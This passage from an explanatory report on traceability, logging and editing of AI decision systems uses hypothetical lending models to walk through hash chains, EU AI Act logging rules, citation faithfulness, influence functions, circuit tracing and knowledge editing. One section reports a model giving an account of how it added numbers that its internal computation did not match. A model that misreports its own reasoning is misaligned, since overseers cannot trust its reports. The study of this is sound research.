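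The result depends on the list of required items, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* explains why that list is hard to settle. People who owe an account and those who receive it may disagree about what is relevant and how much detail to keep. Relevant facts can also change without the agent's involvement, as when an entry in the register is corrected an hour after the query. Forensic investigators have tried to solve this problem by modelling the states a system can be in and using the log to reconstruct which ones occurred, but *When is logging sufficient* (2025) notes that this approach has practical drawbacks.

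A complete log is poor evidence if the lender can rewrite it after a complaint. One protection is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

h_n = H(h_(n-1), e_n)

where e_n is the nth entry. If an employee changes entry 500, its fingerprint and all the later ones stop matching. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so the lender needs to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider at regular intervals. An auditor can measure the protection by altering, deleting and reordering entries in a copy of the log, then counting how many of the changes the check detects. No such check can detect an entry that was false when somebody wrote it, or an event that nobody logged.

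The auditor can also replay decisions by running the recorded inputs through the recorded version of the system. The share of replays that give the original output measures reproducibility. For system A it should be 100%. For system C, the auditor should count matching verdicts separately from matching texts, because a model can give the same verdict in different words.

### Why a language model can answer the same input differently

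A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and most systems then pick one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, a setting called temperature zero. The output can still vary because computers round numbers.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Graphics chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still slightly change their results. Companies usually process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can affect that order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest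 of the text then continues from a different token.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one occurred 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

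They then rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, their improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

The differences can affect accuracy as well as wording. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the type and number of chips and the batch size for a small reasoning model. Its accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

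A replay is therefore no substitute for storing the original output. If system C approves the applicant on a replay, the lender still needs the log to prove that it refused them the first time. Replays are still useful evidence, because if 40 of 100 end in approval, the refusal depended partly on chance, and the lender would have trouble defending it as an application of its policy.

### What EU law requires

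Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and supervise its operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* page mistakenly presents almost the same list as the minimum for all high-risk systems. For a credit model, Article 12 does not explicitly require a log of the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model version, so the provider has to work out which events to log for the article's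 purposes.

These duties do not apply yet. After the 2026 amendment, Article 12 applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit models, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as machinery. Organisations that use a high-risk system will then have to keep its logs for at least six months, as BAUER GROUP notes, and providers will have to keep any logs they control. An applicant who complains after seven months might find the evidence gone, unless other law, such as financial regulation, required the lender to keep it longer.

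Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, links its logging requirements to levels of traceability and covers how to choose which events to log and how to store and protect the logs. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment.

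The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which describes common logging capabilities and an information model, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. Neither was final in June 2026. Once the EU publishes a standard as harmonised, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, mentions only one such standard so far, on quality management.

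### A legal duty without the evidence

Suppose the third lender rents system C from a software firm. The firm sends each application to a language model run by another company, adds a report from the credit register, and converts the model's answer into a score with its own rules. The lender sends in an application and receives the word "refuse". It owes the applicant an explanation of the procedure actually applied, but the other companies carried out most of it.

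In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) observe that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect to an outside AI service tend to log what they send and receive, but often leave out the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds and any later processing.

If the software firm raised the pass mark in April and the model company replaced its model in May, a refusal from that spring could have come from any of several configurations. Without dated records of both changes, nobody can tell which one. Rerunning the application in autumn would test only the system in use by then. Each firm might still consider its log complete because it recorded everything on its own list.

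The Act requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control, but this does not by itself give the lender access to them. The lender is better off settling this in its contracts before the first complaint. It could require every firm to attach the same reference number to its records of a decision, announce changes with dates, and hand over the records on request.

### A perfect log of an opaque model

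Suppose the second lender has solved all these problems. It has stored the application, every weight of system B and every intermediate number. The hash chain is intact, and each replay gives the same output to the last digit. System B is then about as traceable as a system can be under the expert group's definition, but not traceable at all under Kuznietsov and colleagues' definition.

The log is enough to reopen the case if the debt belongs to somebody else, but it does not explain why the network treats this applicant as a bad risk when all the data are correct. PANELFIT states that traceability "facilitates" explainability, which is true in that the log supplies the exact inputs for further experiments, but somebody still has to run them.

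*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) finds a similar gap in software engineering. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish relationships between things such as requirements, tasks and tests. Another definition is how far each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". These definitions imply that a trace will provide reasons, but the record doesn't show whether the reasons are good. If the log shows that the loan officer approved the refusal four seconds after opening it, an inspector knows the officer approved it and can suspect that they did not read it.

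### Citations and what they support

The inspector can look for reasons in the sources of what a model writes. System C might cite section 4 of the lending policy for the rule on late payments. Researchers score such citations with two measures:

citation recall = (statements fully supported by their citations) / (statements that need support)

citation precision = (citations that support their statement) / (all citations)

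If system C makes four statements that need support and its citations fully support three, recall is 0.75. If four of its five citations support the statements they accompany, precision is 0.8. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a model can get high precision by citing a source for only one obvious fact.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check whether the citations in answers from four search services supported the text. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). The services and their models have changed since, so these figures are a poor guide to current performance, but the two measures remain in use.

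A citation can support a statement without being the model's source for it. System C may have learned during training that lenders dislike late payments, written the sentence from memory and then attached section 4. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful in this way. Citation precision does not detect the problem, since it compares the statement only with the cited text. To check for it, the lender could remove section 4 from the input and run the model again. If system C still states the same rule, it did not need the section.

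### Which past loans caused the refusal?

System B does not cite anything, but it learned its weights from past loans. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. The simplest method is to remove one loan, retrain the network and compare the outputs, but doing this for each of a million loans would require training a million new networks.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. For the output f(x) for an applicant x, removing a past loan z has the approximate effect

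change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where n is the number of past loans and L(z) is the network's error on loan z. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how that error changes with each parameter, and so in which direction the loan pulled the parameters during training. H contains the second derivatives of the average error, which measure how firmly the data as a whole hold the parameters in place. The gradient ∇f(x) converts the shift in the parameters into a change in this applicant's output.

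To illustrate the formula, suppose a lender's model gives every borrower the same probability of repayment, θ, and is trained on 100 loans, 80 of which were repaid. Training with the error L = ½(θ - y)², where y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default, gives θ = 0.80. For a default, ∇L is 0.80, and both H and ∇f are 1. The formula predicts that removing one default will raise the output by 0.80/100 = 0.008. Retraining on the other 99 loans gives 80/99 = 0.8081, a rise of 0.0081.

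Koh and Liang made the same comparison for an image classifier. The predicted and actual changes matched closely for a simple linear-type model and had a correlation of 0.86 for a small neural network. Large networks are harder because researchers have to approximate H, which would have billions of rows and columns. The effect of removing one example can also be smaller than the chance difference between two training runs.

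Researchers therefore usually test predictions about groups of examples. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, train new models on many random subsets of the data. They add up the attributions of the examples in each subset to predict the output of the model trained on it, then calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. This still takes too much computation for the largest language models, so the evidence that their attributions are accurate comes mostly from tests on smaller models.

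### Matching text is not a cause

OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a simpler approach. It searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for long passages that appear word for word in a model's answer, and displays the matching documents within seconds. The largest model's training data contains about 4.6 trillion tokens. This search is only possible because the institute publishes its training data, which most companies do not.

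The matches show that the words were in the training data, but not that those documents caused the model to write them. A phrase such as "a history of late payments indicates a higher risk" may occur in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it even if any one of them had been missing. The developers warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

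A document can also affect an answer without sharing a phrase with it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) estimated how training passages influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the largest models, the passages with the highest estimated influence were often related to the output by theme rather than wording. OLMoTrace would miss these passages, but it is well suited to checking whether a model copied something or whether a surprising claim was already in the training data.

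### Following the computation inside a model

Kuznietsov and colleagues' definition requires an auditor to follow the causal chain through the model itself. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a method for producing a readable version of that chain, called an attribution graph. Each graph covers one output for one prompt.

They first train a substitute for part of the language model, the layers of neurons that process each token. The substitute reproduces the layers' outputs using many internal features (30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku), only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as a city or a number that ends in 6.

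The researchers then run a prompt through the original model and record the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and the differences between the substitute's outputs and those of the real layers. They build a version of the model that contains the substitute, holds the attention patterns fixed and adds the recorded differences back as "error nodes". For this prompt, this version's output is identical to the original model's.

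With these things fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. As in system A, these contributions can be read off exactly, and they become the arrows of the graph. The researchers remove the weakest nodes and arrows, group similar features and name the groups. Finally, they suppress or strengthen a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

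The error nodes represent the part of the computation that the graph does not explain. Without them, the best substitute model chose the same next token as the original model in only about half of the test cases. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it may show that information about debt reached the word "refuse", but not why the model attended to the debt at that point.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for prompts of a few dozen words. A loan application with several pages of policy would have been far beyond the method as they used it.

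One of the successes was the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku computing 36 + 59, which contains two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding. The school method is a justification for the answer, since it gives 95, but the graph shows no sign that the model used it.

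The graph is an interpretation and could be wrong, but researchers can test it against the model's account because the two imply different results. If the model carried the 1, interfering with the last digits could also change the tens. If the graph is right, suppressing the features for the last digits should produce answers that are still close to 95 but often end in the wrong digit.

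## Editability: changing the reasoning and getting the intended result

Editability is the degree to which a person can change an identified part of the decision process and get only the intended change in the outputs. A lender that changes how its system treats debt, for example, wants future decisions to change only for the applicants it has in mind. Researchers may instead change a model to understand it, as when they suppress its features for the last digits to learn how it adds.

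Researchers have not settled on common terminology. Guo and colleagues use the broader term "correction". Language-model researchers use "knowledge editing", which *CRANE* (2026) describes as updating specific facts in a deployed model while preserving unrelated knowledge. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses "editable" for explanations that users can rewrite to change the model. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a decision model whose parameters users can change with verifiable, predictable and reversible effects.

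### Changing an outcome, a case or a rule

If a loan officer overrules system C's refusal, the applicant gets the loan, but the system's reasoning doesn't change. If the officer deletes the sentence about late payments and has the model continue from there, the reasoning changes only for that applicant. To change how the lender treats everyone, someone has to edit the rule itself, such as the weight of debt in system A. Chen and colleagues point out that correcting cases one at a time requires inspecting each example, which makes it hard to notice errors that run through the whole model.

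A system can be correctable without being editable. If engineers can fix a fault only by retraining the whole network, they can correct the behaviour but cannot identify the part they changed. Contestability is the ability of the person affected to challenge a decision, and they may get a refusal overturned without anyone changing the model. Prompting also differs from editing. If the third lender adds "ignore the applicant's debts" to system C's instructions, it changes the model's input, and the debts may still affect the decision.

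In system A, setting the debt weight to zero raises this applicant's z from -1.5 to 0.5 and the probability of repayment from 0.18 to 0.62, so the system approves the loan. The lender can work out the side effects in advance. The system would also start approving two other kinds of applicant with high debt: those with a stable income and a clean history, and those with a clean history but no stable income, whose z is exactly 0.

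The second lender could make the same edit to the small linear model that LIME fits around system B's refusal. That model would then ignore debt, but the network would make the same decisions as before, so the edit would only make the explanation less accurate.

### How to measure an edit

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) defines three measures. Reliability means the edited model gives the new output for the input the edit targeted. Generalizability means it also does so for inputs with the same meaning, and locality means it gives its old outputs for unrelated inputs. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists a fourth, portability, which is whether the model can use the new fact in further reasoning.

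Suppose the third lender edits system C so that it no longer treats a loan guarantee as a debt. A tester could check the edit like this.

| Measure | Question to the edited model | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does a loan guarantee count as debt? | No |
| Generalizability | Is someone in debt because they guaranteed a loan? | No |
| Portability | What does an applicant owe whose only liability is a guarantee? | Nothing |
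| Locality | Does an overdraft count as debt? | Yes, as before |

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use scores that take account of how far a probability could have moved:

rewrite score = (p_after - p_before) / (1 - p_before)

neighbourhood score = 1 - |p_after - p_before| / (0.5 + |p_before - 0.5|)

In the rewrite score, p is the probability of the output the editor wants. A score of 1 means the edit made this output certain. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded inputs. The neighbourhood score measures how little the edit changed similar cases it should have left alone. A score of 1 here means no change.

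For the refused applicant, the rewrite score of the edit to system A is (0.62 - 0.18)/(1 - 0.18) = 0.54. For someone with high debt, a clean history and no stable income, the probability of approval rises from 0.12 to 0.50, which gives a neighbourhood score of 1 - 0.38/0.88 = 0.57. That is a bad result if the lender wanted to help only people with stable incomes. If it wanted to stop counting debt against anyone, the increase is part of the intended change and does not belong in the neighbourhood score. Measuring side effects therefore requires first stating which decisions the edit is supposed to change.

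Editability also depends on how much effort an edit takes and whether it can be reversed. Chen and colleagues measure effort by counting the changes people make, the rounds of revision and the minutes spent. An edit is reversible if someone can restore the old parameters. The first lender can do this by writing -2.0 back into the formula, but that does not undo the loans it made in the meantime.

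### Correcting a concept

A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts and then decides from those scores, so a person can correct a score and have the model recompute the decision. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes this as replacing the predicted concept ĉ_i with the person's value c_i and calculating y = f(c) again. For example, if a model overlooks bone spurs in an X-ray, a doctor can mark them as present.

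The second lender's hypothetical bottleneck model gave the applicant 0.9 for stable income, 0.1 for clean history and 0.8 for high debt, so z was -1.15. Suppose a loan officer sees from the bank statements that the "debt" is a loan the applicant guaranteed for a brother. The officer changes the high-debt score from 0.8 to 0, and z becomes -1 + 1.35 + 0.1 = 0.45. The probability of repayment rises to 0.61, and the lender approves the loan.

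If the officer is unsure and enters 0.5, z is -0.55 and the refusal stands. The model approves this applicant only if the officer puts the chance of high debt at 0.225 or less.

Collins and colleagues investigated what happens when people express such doubts. They simulated unsure users on chest X-rays and on images of digits that a model had to add up. Models trained only on definite concept labels benefited much less from the corrections, even when the uncertainty was low. Training on uncertain labels made the models more robust, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful. In a set of bird photographs, the people who labelled the concepts had recorded their confidence only as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These words had to be converted into numbers, and the choice of numbers affected the results.

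A concept correction also applies to only one case, so the network may make the same error on the next guarantee. If the network misread a document, several scores may be wrong, and correcting one does not update the others. If leakage causes the income score to encode the applicant's postcode as well, an officer who replaces the score with 1 removes the postcode's influence along with the error. The decision may then improve for a reason the officer doesn't know about, while the postcode continues to affect applicants whose scores are not corrected.

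### Editing a model of a language model's judgements

IDEA, the system that He and colleagues describe, lets people edit the decision rule instead of a single case. It collects many judgements from a language model, without examining the model's internals, then fits a formula to them and uses the formula to decide.

The language model first describes situations that would lead to each outcome, and IDEA condenses these into yes-or-no factors such as stable employment. IDEA then presents up to 256 combinations of factors and asks how likely the outcome is, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". An algorithm estimates two things together: what number each phrase stands for, and the parameters of a logistic model:

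P(approve) = σ(α + Σ β_j·f_j + Σ γ_ij·f_i·f_j)

Here σ is the function that system A uses to turn z into a probability, f_j is 1 if factor j is present and 0 if not, β_j is the factor's weight, and γ_ij is the extra effect of factors i and j occurring together. System A is a special case with α = -1 and no joint effects. For a new application, the language model determines which factors are present. If the text doesn't show whether some factors are present, the model fills in those values 50 times, and IDEA averages the resulting probabilities.

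A user excludes a factor by setting its β and all its γ terms to zero. In He and colleagues' loan example, excluding credit history raises the probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%.

Users can also change how much one factor matters relative to another. This is measured by the average marginal effect, the change in probability when a factor switches from 0 to 1, averaged over all combinations of the other factors. In system A, it is about -0.37 for high debt and +0.27 for stable income. If a user asks for one factor to have three times the effect of another, IDEA searches for parameters that meet this condition exactly, keep the average z constant and change the remaining factors as little as possible.

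He and colleagues compared exclusion by editing with exclusion by instruction. They measured

effect reduction ratio = 1 - (ΔP with the exclusion)/(ΔP without it)

where ΔP is the average difference in probability between cases with and without the factor. If high debt normally lowers system C's probability of approval by 0.40, and still lowers it by 0.30 after the instruction to ignore debt, the ratio is 0.25.

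IDEA's ratio was 1.00. Qwen-3 language models given instructions had ratios from 0.06 to 0.43 across three model sizes and three ways of obtaining probabilities, and the largest model was not consistently better than the smallest. When told to make one factor a given number of times as influential as another, they missed the requested ratio by 63 to 95%.

IDEA's perfect score follows from the algebra, since a factor multiplied by zero has no effect. The poor results for prompting are more informative, although they come from models with at most 32 billion parameters and from questions about common sense, plans and the order of events. More capable models may follow such instructions better. The formula did not seem to reduce accuracy. IDEA with Qwen-3-32B got 78.6% of decisions right on average across five datasets, compared with 67.7% for the same model reasoning in text and 77.9% for GPT-5.2.

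He and colleagues also gave experts 100 cases that IDEA had decided wrongly. The experts excluded factors they considered irrelevant and added ones they thought were missing. These edits corrected 38 of the errors, while giving equivalent feedback in words to a model that reasoned in text corrected 12. The experiment did not measure how many correct decisions the same edits would have made wrong, so it is evidence of reliability but not of locality.

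### Does the guarantee survive proxies?

IDEA guarantees that an excluded factor has no effect as long as the other factors stay the same, but in real applications the other factors often change with it. Suppose 80% of applicants without high debt have a clean credit history, compared with 30% of those with high debt, and the two groups have similar incomes. After the first lender sets system A's debt weight to zero, people with high debt still score 1.0 × (0.8 - 0.3) = 0.5 lower on average, because credit history still counts.

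This is acceptable if the lender wanted to stop penalising debt itself. It would not be enough if the excluded factor were ethnicity and the lender wanted to end a disparity between groups. Refitting the model after the exclusion could make the disparity worse, because the algorithm may give correlated factors more weight to replace the lost information. When He and colleagues removed factors one at a time from a German credit dataset and refitted the model, accuracy fell by only 3.2% on average and by 8.4% at most. They suggest that correlated factors made up for the missing ones.

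In IDEA, an excluded factor can also influence a single decision through the other factors. The language model uses the whole application to fill in factors that the text leaves open. Suppose debt is excluded, and an application mentions heavy debts but not the applicant's job. The model may then fill in unstable employment more often, and employment still has a weight. He and colleagues designed this step to preserve such correlations. Their exclusion test held the other factors constant, so it could not detect this indirect influence.

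The lender could test for it by changing the debts in the text of an application and rerunning the whole process, including the language model's reading. He and colleagues also inspected the factors generated for 300 cases and found none spurious or biased, but they call this a limited audit.

### Rewriting the explanation so that the model changes

The second lender's edit to LIME's substitute failed because nothing connects the substitute to the network's weights. Chen and colleagues built CoExplain, which provides this connection for small networks. CoExplain trains a decision tree to imitate the network and uses the tree as the explanation. When a user rewrites the tree, CoExplain converts the new tree into a network that replaces the original.

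The conversion works because a tree is made of simple logical steps. A test such as "debt of at least £20,000" becomes two units, one active when the answer is yes and the other when it is no. A path that requires two answers, p and q, becomes a unit that computes max(0, p + q - 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. If several paths lead to the same verdict, a final unit computes min(1, their sum). To allow further training, CoExplain replaces the yes-or-no test with a smooth curve, so the network may deviate from the written rule for applicants close to a threshold.

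Users can then ask the program to improve their rules. It can adjust only the thresholds or also reorganise the tree, with a penalty for departing from what the user wrote.

Chen and colleagues tested this with 43 students. One group could only read the AI's rules, another could edit them by hand, and the third used CoExplain. Everyone worked on predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. The researchers had trained the AI on data that did not fit the guidelines they gave the participants, so that the participants would have something to correct.

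| Result | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's outputs predicted correctly: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| AI's outputs predicted correctly: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| AI's outputs predicted correctly: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on data like its original training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on data that fit the guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
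| Changes needed to turn the AI's rules into the guidelines | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Edits made | none | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| Editing time in minutes | none | 7.2 | 3.4 |

Editing brought the AI's rules much closer to the guidelines, and CoExplain roughly halved the editing time. The AI also became more accurate on data that fit the guidelines, although the overall difference between the groups in this accuracy was not statistically significant. However, accuracy on the kind of data the AI had learned from fell by 19 percentage points with editing by hand and 9 with CoExplain. This would be a serious side effect for an organisation that still receives such cases.

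The better predictions do not show that editing helps people understand a model they cannot edit. Each group was predicting a different AI, and people who had edited theirs were partly predicting their own rules. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Chen and colleagues also warn that users who lack knowledge of the subject can teach the AI their mistakes.

The trees matched the networks' outputs in about 97% of cases, so people read a close approximation of the AI's behavior. But each task had only four or five input features, and no tree had more than 16 leaves. A faithful tree for system B, with its several hundred numbers, would probably be too large for anyone to rewrite. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing large models into modules that people could edit separately, but have not tested this.

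### Editing facts in a network's weights

A language model has no tree to rewrite, so researchers try to find the weights that produce a fact and change those. The best-known methods are ROME and MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Both treat a layer's weight matrix W as a memory that maps a key k to a value m. The key is the model's internal state after it has read the name of a subject, and the value leads to the answer.

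Suppose a model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and an editor wants "English". The editor first searches for a value m that would make the model answer "English", then changes the matrix so that the key leads to that value. The simplest such change is

Δ = (m - Wk)·kᵀ / (kᵀk)

which gives (W + Δ)k = m. Any other key k' now produces a value that differs from the old one by (m - Wk)·(kᵀk')/(kᵀk). A key that has nothing in common with k gives the same value as before, while a similar key gives a noticeably different one, so the edit is most likely to disturb facts about similar subjects. ROME reduces this effect by using statistics about many other keys. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once.

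These methods did extremely well in early tests, but Yang and colleagues found that the tests were too easy. Testers worded the question exactly as they had worded the edit, and before the model produced each word of its answer, they gave it the correct words up to that point. They also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid whatever came after it. One model, edited to answer "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, went on to write "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

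Yang and colleagues instead let the models answer normally and used another language model to judge the whole answer. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had originally answered wrongly. FT-M retrains selected weights, MEND uses a second network to compute the weight changes, and GRACE and WISE store new facts in added components.

| Method | Success, older test | Success, realistic test | Success after 1,000 successive edits | Locality after 1,000 successive edits |
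|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

Average success for a single edit was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the older tests. After 1,000 successive edits, average success across all three models was 9.3% and locality was 21.3%, as new edits damaged earlier ones. GRACE left unrelated answers unchanged but hardly ever produced the intended new answer, so a high locality score can mean that an edit had little effect. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and newer methods may handle repeated edits better.

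An edit may change the answer without changing the conclusions that depend on it. Researchers call these further changes the edit's ripple effects. If guarantees no longer count as debt, the applicant's total debt should fall, and so should the ratio of debt to income. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports high success on the edited facts but substantially lower accuracy on questions that require several steps. The gap was wider in smaller models. It also appeared when the researchers put the new fact in the prompt instead of the weights, so part of the difficulty may lie in the models' reasoning.

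Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspect that many edits do not change a fact. Models edited to give Danielle Darrieux's mother language as English still answered "English" when asked to complete the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". All nine methods tested collapsed on such negated prompts, on all four datasets. The models tended to give the same answer even when the edit itself had stated that the language was not English. This suggests that the edit had linked the name to the word "English", regardless of what the rest of the sentence meant.

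Even unedited language models can make mistakes with negation, so this test alone might exaggerate the problem. But performance also dropped significantly when Liu and colleagues asked whether the new statement was true or false, which requires the same knowledge but not the answer "English". They argue that these methods fail because they are designed to produce a given output with the smallest possible change.

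Edits can also fail in models that reason before they answer. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an edited model could produce the right next word, but its reasoning often led back to the outdated fact. Sometimes the reasoning included a plausible but made-up explanation that kept it coherent. *CRANE* found further failures in models that reason about images as well as text, and notes that standard measures missed these failures because they don't examine the reasoning. System C might therefore answer that a guarantee isn't a debt, but still count the brother's loan as a debt in the paragraph that leads to its verdict.

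### Finding a fact and changing it are different problems

ROME's designers chose which layers to edit with a method called causal tracing. The tester adds noise to the model's representation of the subject so that the model can no longer give the right answer. The tester then restores the original internal state at one place and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle's location and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise lowers that probability to 0.001. If restoring one layer raised it to 0.5, that layer would seem to carry much of the information.

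Editing a fact can work even at a layer other than the one where tracing locates it. Hase and colleagues tested this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but tracing located many of the facts elsewhere. The average rewrite score was still 99% at layer 6, and it was above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of -0.13).

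The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The tracing result never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that a model gathers information about a subject over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing can still be right about where the information is, but it does not show an editor where to intervene. The experiments covered short factual sentences and fairly small models, so the relationship could be closer for other kinds of knowledge.

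### Does a successful edit prove an explanation faithful?

People often use edits as evidence for explanations. Suppose the second lender's engineers claim that system B refused the applicant because certain units in the network represent high debt. They suppress those units, and the network approves the loan. This result alone does not show that the explanation was faithful.

How much the approval proves depends on how likely it would have been if the explanation were false:

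strength of the evidence = P(edit succeeds | explanation is true) / P(edit succeeds | explanation is false)

If the edit would succeed 99% of the time in the first case and 96% in the second, the ratio is 1.03, and success provides almost no evidence. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that this is roughly true of ROME, since it works nearly as well at layers where tracing does not find the fact. In system B, suppressing the units might have damaged the network so badly that it now approves nearly everyone, or the units might represent the applicant's postcode.

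An edit can also make a false explanation true. If a CoExplain user writes a rule about debt and the program builds a network from it, the rule describes the new network well but does not explain why the old network refused anyone.

A failed edit is not conclusive either, because high debt may have contributed to a refusal even if removing it leaves the decision unchanged. A recent default may be enough for the lender to refuse the applicant anyway. Or, if engineers suppress the network's units for debt, later layers may infer the debt from monthly repayments. Similarly, an edited reasoning model can return to the old fact a few sentences later.

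Engineers can get better evidence by making predictions that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. Before they suppress the debt units, they could write down which of a thousand other applicants will get a higher probability, roughly how much higher, and whose result will stay the same. They should also make equally large changes to units that supposedly have nothing to do with debt. If only suppressing the debt units has the predicted effects, general damage to the model probably didn't cause the approval. If those units had represented postcode instead, suppressing them would have affected different applicants.

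System A passes such a test perfectly, because its formula gives the effect of any new weight on all eight kinds of applicant. For system B, even a good result would show only that debt acts through those units, and would not rule out other routes. The lender may still want to keep an edit that gives the right decisions, even if it doesn't know why the edit works. But its letter to the refused applicant should not cite the edit's success as proof of why the original network refused the loan.
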